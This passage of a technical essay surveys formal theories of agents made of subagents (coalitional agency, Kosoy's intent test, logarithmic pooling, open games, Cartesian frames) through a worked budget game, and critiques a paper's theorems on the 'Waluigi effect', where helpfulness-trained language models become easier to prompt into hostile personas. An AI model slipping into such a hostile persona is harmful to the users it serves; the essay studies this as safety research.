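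The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued the second point in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*. A committee that looks ahead can accept anchovy because it expects pepperoni to follow, without forming a general preference between mushroom and anchovy. Without foresight, a committee can't see what it would gain from an agreement, so it has no reason to sign one. The argument therefore works best when someone with foresight, such as a designer, sets up a committee that lacks it. One reply was that Thornley's rule may complete the preferences anyway, one decision at a time.

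Another reader doubted that the members would always find a contract, citing the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. When a buyer and a seller each privately know what a good is worth to them, no voluntary procedure without outside subsidy can in general guarantee that they trade whenever both could gain. I think this objection matters more for firms, because a department usually knows its own costs better than anyone else does.

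### Ngo's case against weighted sums

Private information is also central to coalitional agency, a theory that Richard Ngo proposed in 2025 after leaving OpenAI to work independently. In this theory, an agent consists of subagents that cooperate and compete, each subagent consists of smaller ones, and so on. In a separate post, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo connects the idea to whether AI systems will protect their existing goals.

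Ngo admired active inference for treating beliefs and goals as the same kind of thing, but objected that its agents behave strategically towards each other while the goals inside each agent cooperate. The main obstacle to a goal is often another goal, so he expected goals that learn from experience to develop ways of winning such conflicts. A theory that allows strategy between agents but not within them treats one level as special, so it is not scale-free.

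He objected to Harsanyi's weighted sum with another Alice and Bob, whose utilities are proportional to how much cake they get. If Alice has the greater weight, the merged agent gives her all the cake. If Bob does, he gets it all. With equal weights the merged agent doesn't care who gets it, so the smallest bribe could decide the matter. No choice of weights makes it prefer an even split. (Garrabrant's product does. With ten slices, it is highest at 5 × 5 = 25.)

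A commenter objected that this misjudges agents whose utility really is linear, because they would happily accept a lottery. Suppose cake is equally likely to be cheaper to make for Alice or for Bob, and always making it for that person yields 11 slices instead of 10. Each then expects 5.5 slices, which is better than a certain 5. If extra cake were worth less and less to them, maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities would lead to some kind of split anyway.

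Ngo agreed with all of this but said the deal fails when the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Alice and Bob would both have a reason to lie about their costs. Whoever turned out to be getting no cake would have a reason to quit. An ally of Alice could also sell the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's resources to her.

A second commenter argued that two merging agents should take every mutual gain, and that any arrangement that does so maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, perhaps after a coin toss to choose the weights. Ngo answered that agents can only merge in ways they can trust. Giving Alice full control on condition that she respects Bob's interests might waste nothing, but Bob cannot enforce that condition. Both may therefore prefer to keep some power and accept some waste, as democracies do.

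### Procedures that members have reason to follow

Ngo concluded that a coalition should be an incentive-compatible decision procedure, meaning one that each member does best by following. His standard example is dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. He also suggested giving each subagent its own type of decision, picking a subagent at random, holding votes between two options, or letting one subagent decide whom to delegate to. The members would bargain over the procedure rather than outcomes, because they can't foresee every decision they will face.

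We can try some of these on the original budget game. In every case but the first, the procedure itself must control both parts of the budget.

| Procedure | What happens | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Each department controls its own part | both hoard | 1, 1 |
| The firm maximises the sum of the payoffs that departments report | a department can gain by exaggerating | depends on the reports |
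| A random department decides | HS or SH | 2.5, 2.5 |
| The departments vote between SS and HH | both choose SS | 3, 3 |

In the second row, the first department can make the firm pick HS by doubling its reported payoffs, as long as the second is honest. This illustrates Ngo's objection to sums. But the first row shows that good incentives aren't enough. Letting each department control its own part, which is one of Ngo's suggestions, gives the original game, in which each department does best to hoard. The last row works well only because someone has already removed HS and SH from the ballot.

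### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo also approached the problem from active inference. Here, a subagent is a cluster of roughly consistent beliefs and goals, and its size depends on how much consistency we require. The usual approach averages subagents' conflicting predictions, giving more weight to the more confident ones. Ngo pointed out that a subagent could gain by misrepresenting its predictions, and he proposed a different mechanism for each of three tasks.

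For beliefs, he proposed a prediction market in which subagents buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. Subagents that predict well gain wealth and influence, as in the market made of markets. Subagents can also specialise, and they profit from correcting each other's inconsistencies.

Actions need a different mechanism, because a complicated plan succeeds only if all its parts are coordinated. Ngo proposed auctions based on BRIA, a framework that Abram Demski and others developed. Subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the reward it earns. A subagent that expects a reward of 4 and bids 6 expects to lose 2, which discourages exaggeration. (A commenter noted that overbidding might still benefit a subagent in the long run if it misled the others.) The auction also requires deciding beforehand what counts as a reward. If the reward for a plan in the budget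 game is the firm's total, a subagent proposing SS can bid up to 6 and outbid one proposing HS, which can bid only 5. If the reward is just the winner's own payoff, HS is worth 5 to the first department and SS only 3.

Members make that decision through the third mechanism, voting on values. A market can't settle values because no later event shows which were right. Following Newberry and Ord, Ngo suggested random ballot voting, which gives each option a chance of winning proportional to its share of the votes. Because the result is a lottery, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. Ngo also expected members to form coalitions by switching their votes to compromises.

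In the budget game, if each department votes for its favourite outcome, they get HS or SH and expect 2.5 each, whereas if both vote for SS, they get 3 each. But if only the second votes for SS, the first expects (5 + 3)/2 = 4 and the second expects (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. Whatever the other does, each department does best to vote for its own favourite, so the vote has the same structure as the original dilemma. The compromise needs a binding agreement, which the firm lacked in the first place. Ngo himself noted that members also have a reason to start with extreme demands so that others will concede more.

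### Where the two routes might meet

Bargaining between utility maximisers produces a decision procedure, but Ngo conceded that a procedure needn't have beliefs or goals of its own. Kulveit saw the same defect in theories where agents vote and produce a contract. The market's prices and the result of the vote do give a coalition something like beliefs and goals, but Ngo chose the markets, auctions and votes by judgement.

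His coalitional agency hypothesis is that the routes converge, in that utility maximisers who bargained ideally over procedures would in many cases settle on something like the combination of market, auction and vote. As evidence he cited Andrew Critch's work on negotiable reinforcement learning, in which agents with different beliefs agree to bet their influence on their predictions. The two departments that are each 90 per cent sure of opposite things about demand could make such a bet, and the one that proved right would have more say afterwards. Critch's work supports the market for beliefs but not the auction or the vote.

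To prove the hypothesis, one would have to specify which agents are bargaining, which procedures they can choose from and what solution they reach, then derive all three mechanisms from that. An ordinary class of agents that reliably settled on something else would count against it. Wentworth and Lorell's contracts are a candidate, since their committee turns into a single utility maximiser. But the hypothesis is hedged with "in many cases" and "something like", so no single counterexample could refute it as it stands. The budget game can't test it either, because two departments facing one known decision can agree on SS and don't need a general procedure. Ngo called the work vague and tentative and asked for mathematical collaborators. He later co-authored *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which has theorems about a different model,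 in which agents are probability distributions.

One critic objected that if every agent consists of subagents, the division never ends, and that a simple chess program has a clear goal but no subagents. Ngo answered that the division stops at subagents with very narrow tasks, such as picking up a cup within the next second. The critic also thought a coalition would be unstable, because its members could choose a leader at random and become an ordinary maximiser. Ngo replied that this wastes too much. The budget game supports his reply, since a random leader gives each department 2.5 and SS gives each 3.

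Another commenter doubted that the theory should be scale-free. An animal's organs survive or die together, so evolution strongly favors cooperation among them, whereas animals in a group also compete with each other. This difference would make the level of the individual special in the world, not just in the theory.

### Kosoy's test for collective intent

None of these mechanisms comes with a test for whether the resulting coalition is an agent. Vanessa Kosoy proposed one in her reply to Kulveit, the toy model that the first section introduced. An agent has a set D of possible decisions, W is the set of possible worlds, and a known process G gives the probabilities of the outcomes for each decision and world. A decision *d** counts as intended if there are a belief ζ and a utility function *u* for which *d** is the only decision that maximises

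E[*u*(*o*)], with *w* drawn from ζ(*d*) and *o* from G(*d*, *w*).

An agent's belief may depend on its decision, so the agent can expect others to anticipate what it does. When we test a group, we treat the choices of everyone outside it as part of the world.

In the earlier example of two players who both flip a coin, this kind of belief lets each player's flip count as intended. If the first player wants the results to match and expects the second player to foil any definite call, calling heads or tails is worth 0 and flipping is worth ½.

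Kosoy states a general geometric rule for cases where nothing outside the group can vary. If we plot each decision as a point whose coordinates are its outcome probabilities, an intended decision must be a corner of the resulting shape. The pair's double flip fails this test because it is in the middle.

In the budget game, HH passes the test, but so do SS, SH and HS, because we can always give the chosen outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. The test can't exclude any outcome the firm chooses with certainty, so it is much too permissive.

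One remedy is to require the same utility function to explain an agent's choices in several situations. The firm fails this test because no single aim explains the equilibria of both the original game and the variant where hoarding against a sharer brings 2, as we saw with open games. Each department passes because caring about its own payoff explains its choices in both games. A head office that controlled both choices and wanted the highest total would also pass, because it would pick SS in both games.

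The test is also too strict in a way that the remedy doesn't fix. Suppose the two departments control both choices jointly and, for fairness, toss a coin between HS and SH. Like the double flip, the toss can't be the only best choice, so by Kosoy's test the pair didn't intend it. Garrabrant rejected independence so that a group could want a toss like this.

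## Agents as probability distributions, 2025–2026

Kosoy's test doesn't allow a group to intend a fair coin toss. Defining an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes removes this difficulty, because a coin toss then counts as an agent too. Ngo took this approach with Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor of the University of Chicago in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted a mathematical account of coalitions like those Ngo had described, and in particular of when every member is better off in the coalition.

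The theory starts with a finite set of outcomes. Agent *i* is a distribution Pᵢ that gives each outcome a probability above zero. As in active inference, the agent assigns higher probabilities to outcomes it prefers more strongly, and its utility for outcome *o* is log Pᵢ(*o*). A superagent is another distribution over the same outcomes, so it can itself be part of a larger superagent.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling

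Statisticians have two standard rules for combining distributions. Each gives member *i* a weight βᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The linear pool is the weighted average,

P(*o*) = Σ βᵢPᵢ(*o*),

and the logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric average,

P(*o*) = (1/Z) Π Pᵢ(*o*)^βᵢ,

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

Linear pooling is equivalent to picking a member at random, with probabilities given by the weights, and letting it decide. The market made of markets used linear pooling to form its forecasts. Logarithmic pooling gives each member something close to a veto, because an outcome that one member considers almost impossible stays unlikely even when the others want it.

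Lee, Kondor and Ngo define a superagent as the logarithmic pool of its members. One reason is that the pool comes from averaging the members' utilities, Σ βᵢ log Pᵢ(*o*), then exponentiating and rescaling the average to get a distribution. So although the pool multiplies probabilities, the superagent's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. But the superagent draws outcomes at random instead of always picking the best one. As with Harsanyi, the theory takes the weights as given.

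The other reason comes from neural networks. A language model computes a score for every possible next word or word fragment, then exponentiates and rescales the scores to get probabilities. If several parts of the network add to the scores, the resulting distribution is a logarithmic pool.

### The welfare gap

A member's welfare gap is

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ].

The first term is the member's expected utility if the pool determines the outcome, and the second is its expected utility if its own distribution does. A positive difference means the member is better off in the pool.

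Suppose the two departments have ruled out HH. Each mainly wants SS, but would also quite like to be the only one that hoards.

| | HS | SH | SS | Each department's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First department** | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.83 | |
| **Second department** | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.83 | |
| **Logarithmic pool, equal weights** | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.912 | +0.04 |
| **Linear pool, equal weights** | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.83 | −0.21 |

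For the logarithmic pool, we multiply the two probabilities of each outcome and take the square root. This gives 0.04, 0.04 and 0.83, which sum to 0.91, so we divide each by 0.91 to get the third row. The first department's expected utility rises from −0.494 under its own distribution to −0.453 under the pool, a gain of about 0.04 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Pooling moves probability away from HS. Most of it goes to SS, which the department prefers to HS, and this raises expected utility by 0.135. The rest goes to SH, which lowers expected utility by 0.094.

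The linear pool leaves SS at 0.83. Half the time the first department decides and loses nothing. Otherwise the second department decides, and the first department's expected utility falls from −0.494 to −0.910. Averaged over both cases, the first department loses 0.21.

An identity in the paper's appendix makes it easier to see where gains come from:

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − D_KL(P ‖ Pᵢ).

H is entropy, which measures how random a distribution is, and D_KL is the divergence that appeared in active inference. For the first department, the formula gives 0.49 − 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.04. A divergence is never negative, so a member can gain only if the pool is less random than the member. In a hierarchy where everyone gains at every level, agents would therefore become more predictable with each level up.

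This makes the gain look less like a benefit of cooperation. The first department could also become less random by itself. If it always produced SS, its expected utility would be log 0.83, or −0.19. That is an improvement of 0.31, more than seven times its gain from the coalition. The theory excludes this option because it treats the department's distribution as fixed.

Language model training is also an imperfect precedent for this choice of utility. Lee, Kondor and Ngo justify the choice by pointing out that training maximises the log-probability a model gives to its training text. That text comes from outside the model, so the model does best by matching how often each continuation occurs. The welfare gap instead scores a member on outcomes that the pool produces, so the member does best if the pool always produces the member's favourite outcome.

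### When everyone can gain

With only two outcomes, it is impossible for everyone to gain. If a member gives the first outcome probability *xᵢ* and the pool gives it *x*, the gap simplifies to

Δᵢ = (*x* − *xᵢ*) log(*xᵢ*/(1 − *xᵢ*)).

The logarithm is positive when the member leans towards the first outcome and negative when it leans towards the second, so a member gains only if the pool leans further in the same direction. The pool of two different members always lies between them, so at least one of them loses. For example, if two members with equal weights give the first outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the pool gives it 0.71. The first member gains 0.04 and the second loses 0.12. If the two members lean in opposite directions, both lose. With more than two members, the same argument shows that at least one of the two most extreme members loses.

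Linear pooling fails however many outcomes there are. The weighted average of the members' gaps is

Σ βᵢH(Pᵢ) − H(P) − Σ βᵢD_KL(P ‖ Pᵢ).

A mixture of different distributions is more random than its components are on average, so the first two terms together are negative. The last term can only lower the result, so the average gap is negative and at least one member must lose.

With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone. The paper's general construction follows the same pattern as the table. Each of *n* members gives a small probability ε to a private outcome, a far smaller one, ε^(*n*+1), to everyone else's private outcomes, and the rest to an outcome they all want. Pooling nearly eliminates the private outcomes, because each has only one supporter. For small enough ε everyone gains, whatever the weights, as long as no single member has all the weight. (The construction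 uses one more outcome than there are members, but we can cover larger groups by adding copies of members, since copies gain exactly as much as the originals.)

Whether anyone gains also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If we record only whether somebody hoarded, which merges HS and SH, both departments give hoarding a probability of 0.17. The pool then matches them both, and nobody gains. But if we pool first and merge afterwards, the probability of hoarding is 0.088. The order of pooling and merging therefore changes the resulting firm, as it could with Cartesian frames. Linear pooling gives 0.17 in either order.

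Some groups of agents can't form a coalition that benefits every member, whatever the weights. Suppose three agents each have a different favourite among three outcomes, and each gives its favourite probability 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. An agent is then better off only if the pool gives its favourite more than 0.98, and the pool can't do that for two agents at once. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove a general result of this kind with a limiting argument.

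They also prove that nobody gains by joining a pool that makes all outcomes equally likely, which bears on Ngo's own objection to weighted sums. Suppose Alice and Bob each gain the same amount of utility from every slice of cake they get. With equal weights, all eleven ways of dividing ten slices have the same average utility, so the pool makes them equally likely. The pool still doesn't favour an even split, but both Alice and Bob lose by joining it, so the merger at least counts as a bad one in this theory.

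### The budget game

We can apply the theory to the original budget game by reusing the preference prior from active inference, which makes an outcome's probability proportional to e to the power of its payoff.

| | SS | HS | SH | HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First department** | 11.7% | 86.2% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| **Second department** | 11.7% | 0.6% | 86.2% | 1.6% |
| **Firm** | 42.6% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 5.8% |

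The firm wants SS most, and its preferences are derived from those of its departments, which most of the other formalisms could not do. But each department expects a payoff of 4.67 under its own distribution and only 2.63 under the firm's, so both have large negative gaps. Changing the weights can't close both gaps, because the two departments can't both average 4.67 when no outcome has a total payoff above 6.

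By the paper's standard, these departments have no reason to form a firm. This is wrong for the budget game, where departments that act separately end up at HH with 1 each and would gain 1.63 from the pool. The welfare gap compares membership with the member getting its way completely, whereas Nash's bargaining theory compares it with what happens if nobody agrees. A version of the gap with HH as the fallback would handle this game better, but the theorems would need new proofs.

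The theory also leaves out how the departments would carry out the firm's distribution. A pool assigns probabilities to joint outcomes as though a single decision-maker controlled both parts of the budget.

Using one distribution for both beliefs and goals causes another problem. The paper's first definition separates them, giving each agent a distribution Pᵢ and a welfare function, which makes it easy for everyone to gain. For example, suppose one agent is nearly certain of outcome A but wants B, a second is nearly certain of B but wants C, and a third is nearly certain of C but wants A. Pooling their distributions with equal weights raises the probability of each agent's preferred outcome from nearly zero to one third.

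Defining utility as log Pᵢ means the theory can't represent an agent that expects something it doesn't want. The two departments in the earlier example are each 90 per cent sure of opposite things about demand. Their pool gives a rise 50 per cent, which is a reasonable forecast, but the theory counts each department as losing 0.88 because it treats the department that fears a fall as wanting one.

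### Agents inside agents

Logarithmic pooling meets the basic requirement for nesting. If we replace a member with a group whose pooled distribution equals that member's, and divide the member's weight among the group in proportion to their weights in the group's pool, the larger pool doesn't change, because the exponents multiply. A holding company therefore gets the same distribution whether it pools its firms or pools all their departments directly. The market made of markets had a similar property.

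The benefits don't pass down in the same way. Suppose the first department from the earlier example consists of two equally weighted teams.

| | HS | SH | SS | Gap from joining the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First department** | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.83 | +0.04 |
| **Team A** | 0.162 | 0.0001 | 0.838 | −0.20 |
| **Team B** | 0.080 | 0.503 | 0.417 | −0.03 |

Pooling the two teams gives exactly the department, and the department gains from the firm, but both teams lose. Team A loses because it strongly dislikes SH, which the firm produces 4.4 per cent of the time. Team B loses because SH is its favourite outcome and the firm rarely produces it. The paper's proof moves Team A's probability for one outcome towards zero and adjusts Team B's to compensate, so Team A's loss grows without limit while the firm stays the same.

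This describes the kind of conflict between levels that Kulveit asked for, using the same definition at every level. It doesn't settle his cult case, because a member whose distribution has become identical to the group's has a gap of zero, however that came about.

Two further results concern small changes. First, if a superagent has members who all gain, then so does any superagent with a sufficiently similar distribution. To find the new members, we multiply each old member's probabilities by the ratio of the new superagent's to the old one's, and rescale. Second, we can't manufacture a contented coalition by splitting an agent into copies of itself with slight variations. To a first approximation the copies' gains, multiplied by their weights, sum to zero, so a gain for one is a loss for another. (The proof sets aside the special case in which every first-order effect is zero.)

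### Which parts are real?

The mathematics allows the first department to contain Team B, even though SH is the outcome the department likes least. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that any agent can be split into any number of distinct subagents, with any weights, as long as at least two are positive. To split an agent P into two equally weighted parts, we can choose any distribution Q as the first part and make the second proportional to P²/Q, which offsets the first part's departures from P. With more parts, we can choose all but one freely. A companion theorem lets us specify several parts in advance and still recover the original agent.

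The paper presents this as a strength, because a person may have an unlimited number of overlapping desires. But it means that a split is not evidence that the agent contains those parts. Anyone who claims that a firm secretly contains a part that wants SH can always produce a split with such a part. Treating that split as evidence repeats the lectern mistake, this time about the inside of an agent.

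Requiring every part to gain from membership rules out the two teams, but it still leaves too many spurious splits. For example, the distributions (0.176, 0.010, 0.814) and (0.009, 0.160, 0.831) pool to the same firm as our two original departments, and both gain. There are infinitely many such pairs, because we can always change one member slightly and adjust the other to match without turning a gain into a loss.

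Evidence about the agent's real parts would have to come from more than a single distribution. We could observe the agent in many situations and assume that its members stay the same while their weights change. With two members, the logarithms of the pool's probabilities would then always lie on one line, apart from rescaling. Real behaviour could fail this test, so passing it would be some evidence for the assumption. But other pairs of points on the line would fit equally well, so we still wouldn't know which two were the members. To find out, we would have to look inside the agent or intervene on its parts separately.

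### Luigi and Waluigi

The paper's main application is to personas, the characters a language model can adopt. Some users had noticed that a model could become easier to prompt into hostility after developers trained it to be helpful. They called this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's malicious counterpart in Nintendo's video games. Lee, Kondor and Ngo treat the model as a weighted pool of personas and ask what happens to the others when training raises the weight of the helpful persona, Luigi.

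They describe persona *i* by its log profile,

*vᵢ*(*o*) = log Pᵢ(*o*) − E_P[log Pᵢ],

which is positive for outcomes the persona likes more than it likes the model's average output. The overlap of two profiles is

⟨*vᵢ*, *vⱼ*⟩ = Σ P(*o*)*vᵢ*(*o*)*vⱼ*(*o*).

A persona is aligned with Luigi if their overlap is zero or positive, and anti-aligned if it is negative. The length ‖*v*‖ of a profile is the square root of its overlap with itself. If the weights change by small amounts Δβᵢ, the model's log-probability for *o* changes by about Σ Δβᵢ*vᵢ*(*o*).

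Now suppose Luigi's weight rises by δ, but the length of the total change in log-probabilities must stay within a limit ε. Developers often impose such a limit, by penalising a model for diverging from its earlier version, so that it keeps its other abilities. Ignoring a small remainder, the paper's general inequality says

Σ (Δβᵢ)⁺ |⟨*vᵢ*, *v*_H⟩| + Σ (Δβⱼ)⁻ ⟨*vⱼ*, *v*_H⟩ ≥ δ‖*v*_H‖² − ε‖*v*_H‖.

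Here *v*_H is Luigi's profile. The first sum counts only increases in the weights of anti-aligned personas, and the second counts only decreases in the weights of aligned ones. If δ‖*v*_H‖ is greater than ε, the right side is positive, so at least one anti-aligned persona must gain weight or one aligned persona must lose weight to offset Luigi's extra influence.

The paper also claims that Waluigi's weight must rise in the special case where Waluigi is the only anti-aligned persona and no aligned persona loses weight. The assumptions rule this out. The weights always sum to 1, so if Luigi gains δ and no other aligned persona loses weight, Waluigi must lose at least δ. The appendix's proof of the general inequality is sound, and the error is only in its treatment of this special case.

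In a numerical example, Luigi's profile has length 1, and its weight rises by 0.1 with a limit of 0.02 on the total change. Waluigi's profile is the exact opposite of Luigi's. A twin has the same profile as Luigi, and an indifferent persona gives all outcomes the same probability, so its profile is zero.

| Changes in the other weights | Total change in the model | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
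| Indifferent −0.10 | 0.10 | no |
| Waluigi +0.08, indifferent −0.18 | 0.02 | yes |
| Twin −0.08, indifferent −0.02 | 0.02 | yes |
| Waluigi −0.10 | 0.20 | no |

Only the last row meets the conditions of the special case, and its change is ten times the limit. The second row shows the effect the paper is meant to prove. We can recover a correct theorem by allowing personas with zero overlap to lose weight, because such losses add nothing to the second sum. Waluigi's weight must then rise whenever δ‖*v*_H‖ exceeds ε, if we ignore the remainder. The conclusion still isn't general, because the model can stay close to its old behaviour by replacing one helpful persona with another, as in the third row.

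Even where Waluigi must gain weight, the result doesn't yet explain users' observation that a prompt can easily bring out hostility. The extra weight cancels Luigi's, so the model's overall behaviour hardly changes. The theory describes the model at a single step, and its notation omits the preceding text. To explain the observation, one would have to show that a persona with more weight is easier to bring out with a prompt.

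### Bringing out a bad persona in order to suppress it

The paper uses its last theorem to recommend a strategy called Waluigi shattering, in which developers deliberately bring out the bad persona and then suppress it. For a set A of bad outcomes, a small update changes P(A) by approximately the overlap between the update and the function *g*_A, which equals 1 − P(A) on bad outcomes and −P(A) on the others. The available updates are combinations of the personas' profiles. Under the limit ε, the largest reduction in P(A) is ε times the length of the part of *g*_A that those profiles can reproduce.

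Suppose bad outcomes have probability 10 per cent, so *g*_A has length 0.3. If the existing profiles reproduce a part of length 0.18 and ε is 0.02, the best update lowers the probability to 9.64 per cent. If Waluigi's profile adds a perpendicular part of length 0.24, the total length is 0.3 by Pythagoras's theorem, and the best update lowers the probability to 9.4 per cent. This improvement occurs only if Waluigi's profile contains a component that the existing profiles can't reproduce and that component overlaps with *g*_A. The appendix states these conditions, but the main text omits them.

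The calculation is correct, but it mostly shows that a developer with an extra useful control can do better than one without it. The control doesn't have to be a bad persona, because a new benevolent persona with exactly the opposite profile would allow the same combinations and so the same reduction. The theorem also measures both strategies from the same starting point and leaves out the effect of giving Waluigi weight in the first place. Developers can lower Waluigi's weight only if it has some, and giving it that weight may make bad outcomes more likely, so part of the later reduction could just undo that increase.

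Lee, Kondor and Ngo caution that their analysis is a theoretical baseline and that they don't claim to identify mechanisms in any particular model. They use "persona", "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as heuristic names for components of a probability model, which need not match any circuit or character in a trained network. Their abstract, however, presents the rise of Waluigi and the advantage of shattering as results about language models. The appendices contain proofs but no experiments, so the paper doesn't test either prediction on a trained model.

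*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on how to tell individual minds apart in language models, defines personas more strictly, as stable profiles that an observer can identify again and interpret as characters with broadly coherent beliefs and values. It acknowledges that many roles a model plays don't qualify. The components of a logarithmic pool need not meet any of these conditions. A test of the Waluigi theorem would first have to find personas that meet them, then measure their weights before and after training with a method that doesn't depend on how the researcher chose to split the model into components.

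## Why no formalism has become a shared standard

Ten years after open games appeared, researchers still have no common mathematical language for groups of agents. Most of the formalisms have few users besides the people who proposed them. Active inference has a larger following among scientists who study brains and behaviour, but mainly as a theory of single agents.

### Who uses the formalisms

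*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, an annual survey of the field in which Kulveit, Garrabrant and Ngo work, has a separate entry for hierarchical agency. The stated goal is to model subagents and superagents well enough to specify good relations between them, for example so that an AI system doesn't lose its human-friendly parts. The review estimates that one to ten people work on this full time, and names one funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The five outputs it lists include Kulveit's dialogue, the paper on free-energy equilibria and two items on active inference, but none is about open games or Cartesian frames.

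The next edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, covers the year to 30 November 2025 and includes about 700 links chosen from more than 2,000. It has no separate entry for hierarchical agency. Kulveit and Ngo appear in two broader entries, one on theories for aligning several AI systems and one on aligning things larger or smaller than a single agent. Neither entry lists work on open games or Cartesian frames.

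Most of the research on groups of AI systems listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* uses older tools or none of this mathematics. One paper tests language models with evolutionary game theory. Another uses multi-agent influence diagrams, which show how each agent's decisions and payoffs depend on other variables. A third studies equilibria between programs that simulate each other. Garrabrant is an author of *Factored space models*, which continues his work after Cartesian frames, but the review lists it under research on how minds form concepts.

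These surveys are weak evidence that nobody uses a given formalism. The reviewers spent one or two hours on each entry, and a reader whose group appears in the 2025 edition reported that three titles in the group's section were invented. The surveys also cover only AI safety, while open games are meant for economists and social scientists too.

Other evidence, though, also suggests that these formalisms have had limited uptake. Hedges co-wrote the case study that introduced open games to social scientists, and Zhu, an outsider, discussed them to propose a rival. Garrabrant's readers took up his questions more than his definitions. Research on AI agents did use polynomial functors in 2026, but only to compare interfaces.

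### The formalisms side by side

The table compares the formalisms on Kulveit's three requirements. For the second requirement, it shows how far each can describe conflict between a whole and its parts.

| Formalism | Same type at every level? | Conflict between levels? | Beliefs and goals? | Main theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open games** | yes | only with an extra player for the whole | goals, and beliefs in the Bayesian version | open games form a symmetric monoidal category |
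| **Cartesian frames** | yes | no | neither | adding teammates and then options turns any subagent into the larger agent |
| **Categorical cybernetics** | yes, for controllers | only with an extra controller | goals | a parametrised lens and a selection relation determine an open game |
| **Markets made of markets** | yes | differences in belief only | beliefs | removing an inner market leaves every forecaster's weight unchanged |
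| **Active inference** | yes, if every level has a Markov blanket | partly, when a manager and its subordinates differ | both | inverting each step in reverse order inverts the whole chain |
| **Coalitional agency** | intended | yes, informally | both, informally | none yet |
| **Pooled distributions** | yes | yes, a department can gain while its teams lose | both, but in one distribution | with three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit every member |

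Pooled distributions do best on the three requirements, but they imply that the two departments in the budget game have no reason to form a firm. The theorems in the last column are about different subjects (wiring, ability, learning and welfare), so they can all be true at once. A researcher therefore can't choose between the formalisms by finding out which theorem is correct.

### Translating between them

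Different starting points would matter less if we could translate results from one formalism to another. Part of the translation is done. Ghani and colleagues showed that every open game can be built from lenses, which are also the starting point of categorical cybernetics. Cartesian frames are harder to connect because they start from acts and worlds.

A morphism of Cartesian frames looks much like a lens. It has a forward map *g* : A → B between acts and a backward map *h* : F → E between environments. A lens from (A, E) to (B, F) has a forward map A → B and a backward map A × F → E. We can therefore turn any morphism of frames into a lens by letting the backward map ignore its first input:

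(*a*, *f*) ↦ *h*(*f*).

Chaining two morphisms and then translating gives the same lens as translating and then chaining. But the translation discards the table of worlds, so the first department's frame, with two acts and two environments, becomes the same pair of sets as the frame of a powerless bystander whose two acts lead to SS in both of its environments. Many lenses are also not the translation of any morphism. Head office's fine is one, because its backward map needs the list of departments that hoarded as an input before it can deduct anything.

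We can also try to turn an open game into a frame, with a department's strategies as the acts and the contexts it might face as the environments. If each cell records only the move and the payoff, we keep what the department can do but lose which strategies it accepts, while recording only whether it accepts the strategy loses what it does.

If we record all three, we keep everything about one department but can't combine it with the other, because the tensor product works only for frames over the same set of worlds. Each department's worlds would have to include the other's choices and payoffs, so we would have to describe the firm before we could describe either department. An open game avoids this because it describes a department by its own wires. To turn a frame into an open game, we would have to invent an equilibrium condition, because a frame has no rule for choosing among its acts.

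The two theories also don't match, because agents are objects in the theory of Cartesian frames and morphisms in the theory of open games. *Morphisms of open games* (Hedges, 2017) defines morphisms between open games, so that the games can be treated as objects too. The result is a double category, which has horizontal arrows, vertical arrows and squares that connect them. The horizontal arrows are open games, the vertical arrows are lenses, and the squares are morphisms of open games.

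Open games lack a definition of one game being part of another. A morphism between games could provide one, but *Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* (2020) reported that several definitions of a morphism were still viable. Hedges expected all reasonable definitions to agree when two games have the same wires. A department and its firm have different wires, because the department sends out a single choice and the firm sends out a pair, so the definitions may disagree in the case that matters for nested agents.

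Translation can lose information even between two versions of open games. *Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* connects games with and without randomised strategies by an adjunction, a matched pair of translations in opposite directions that need not undo each other. The two versions aren't interchangeable, because matching pennies has an equilibrium only when the players may randomise.

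Open games have also been connected to logic. In game semantics, logicians interpret statements as games and proofs as strategies, so the games are objects and the strategies are morphisms. *The game semantics of game theory* (Hedges, 2019) links this to open games by showing how both relate to dialectica categories. Lenses form such a category, and dialectica categories already had an interpretation in terms of games. The paper also replaces lenses with a more symmetrical construction for games with computable strategies. In a lens, the move depends only on what came before it, but in the new construction it can also depend on the feedback. This work helps unify two mathematical uses of the word "game", but it doesn't provide a way to determine what an agent made of agents, such as a firm, wants.

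The different starting points keep results from carrying over from one formalism to another, but they don't explain why researchers haven't settled on one and dropped the others.

### New answers to old questions

Kulveit hopes for a theory that does for hierarchical agency what game theory did for conflict and cooperation. In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one Nash equilibrium if the players may randomise. An economist can therefore write down any finite payoff table and know in advance that it has an equilibrium.

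Superagents have no similar guarantee. A composite of open games may have no equilibrium or aim, and a logarithmic pool depends on weights that the theory doesn't specify.

Causal graphs offered a different benefit by helping researchers analyze data they already had. Suppose firms that fine hoarders have more hoarding than firms that don't. Fines might backfire, or firms might introduce them because hoarding is already common. If we draw a graph in which earlier hoarding causes both the fines and the later hoarding, we can use rules that Judea Pearl and others developed to see that we should compare firms with the same level of earlier hoarding. This comparison can reverse the conclusion, so even researchers with no interest in the theory have a reason to learn it.

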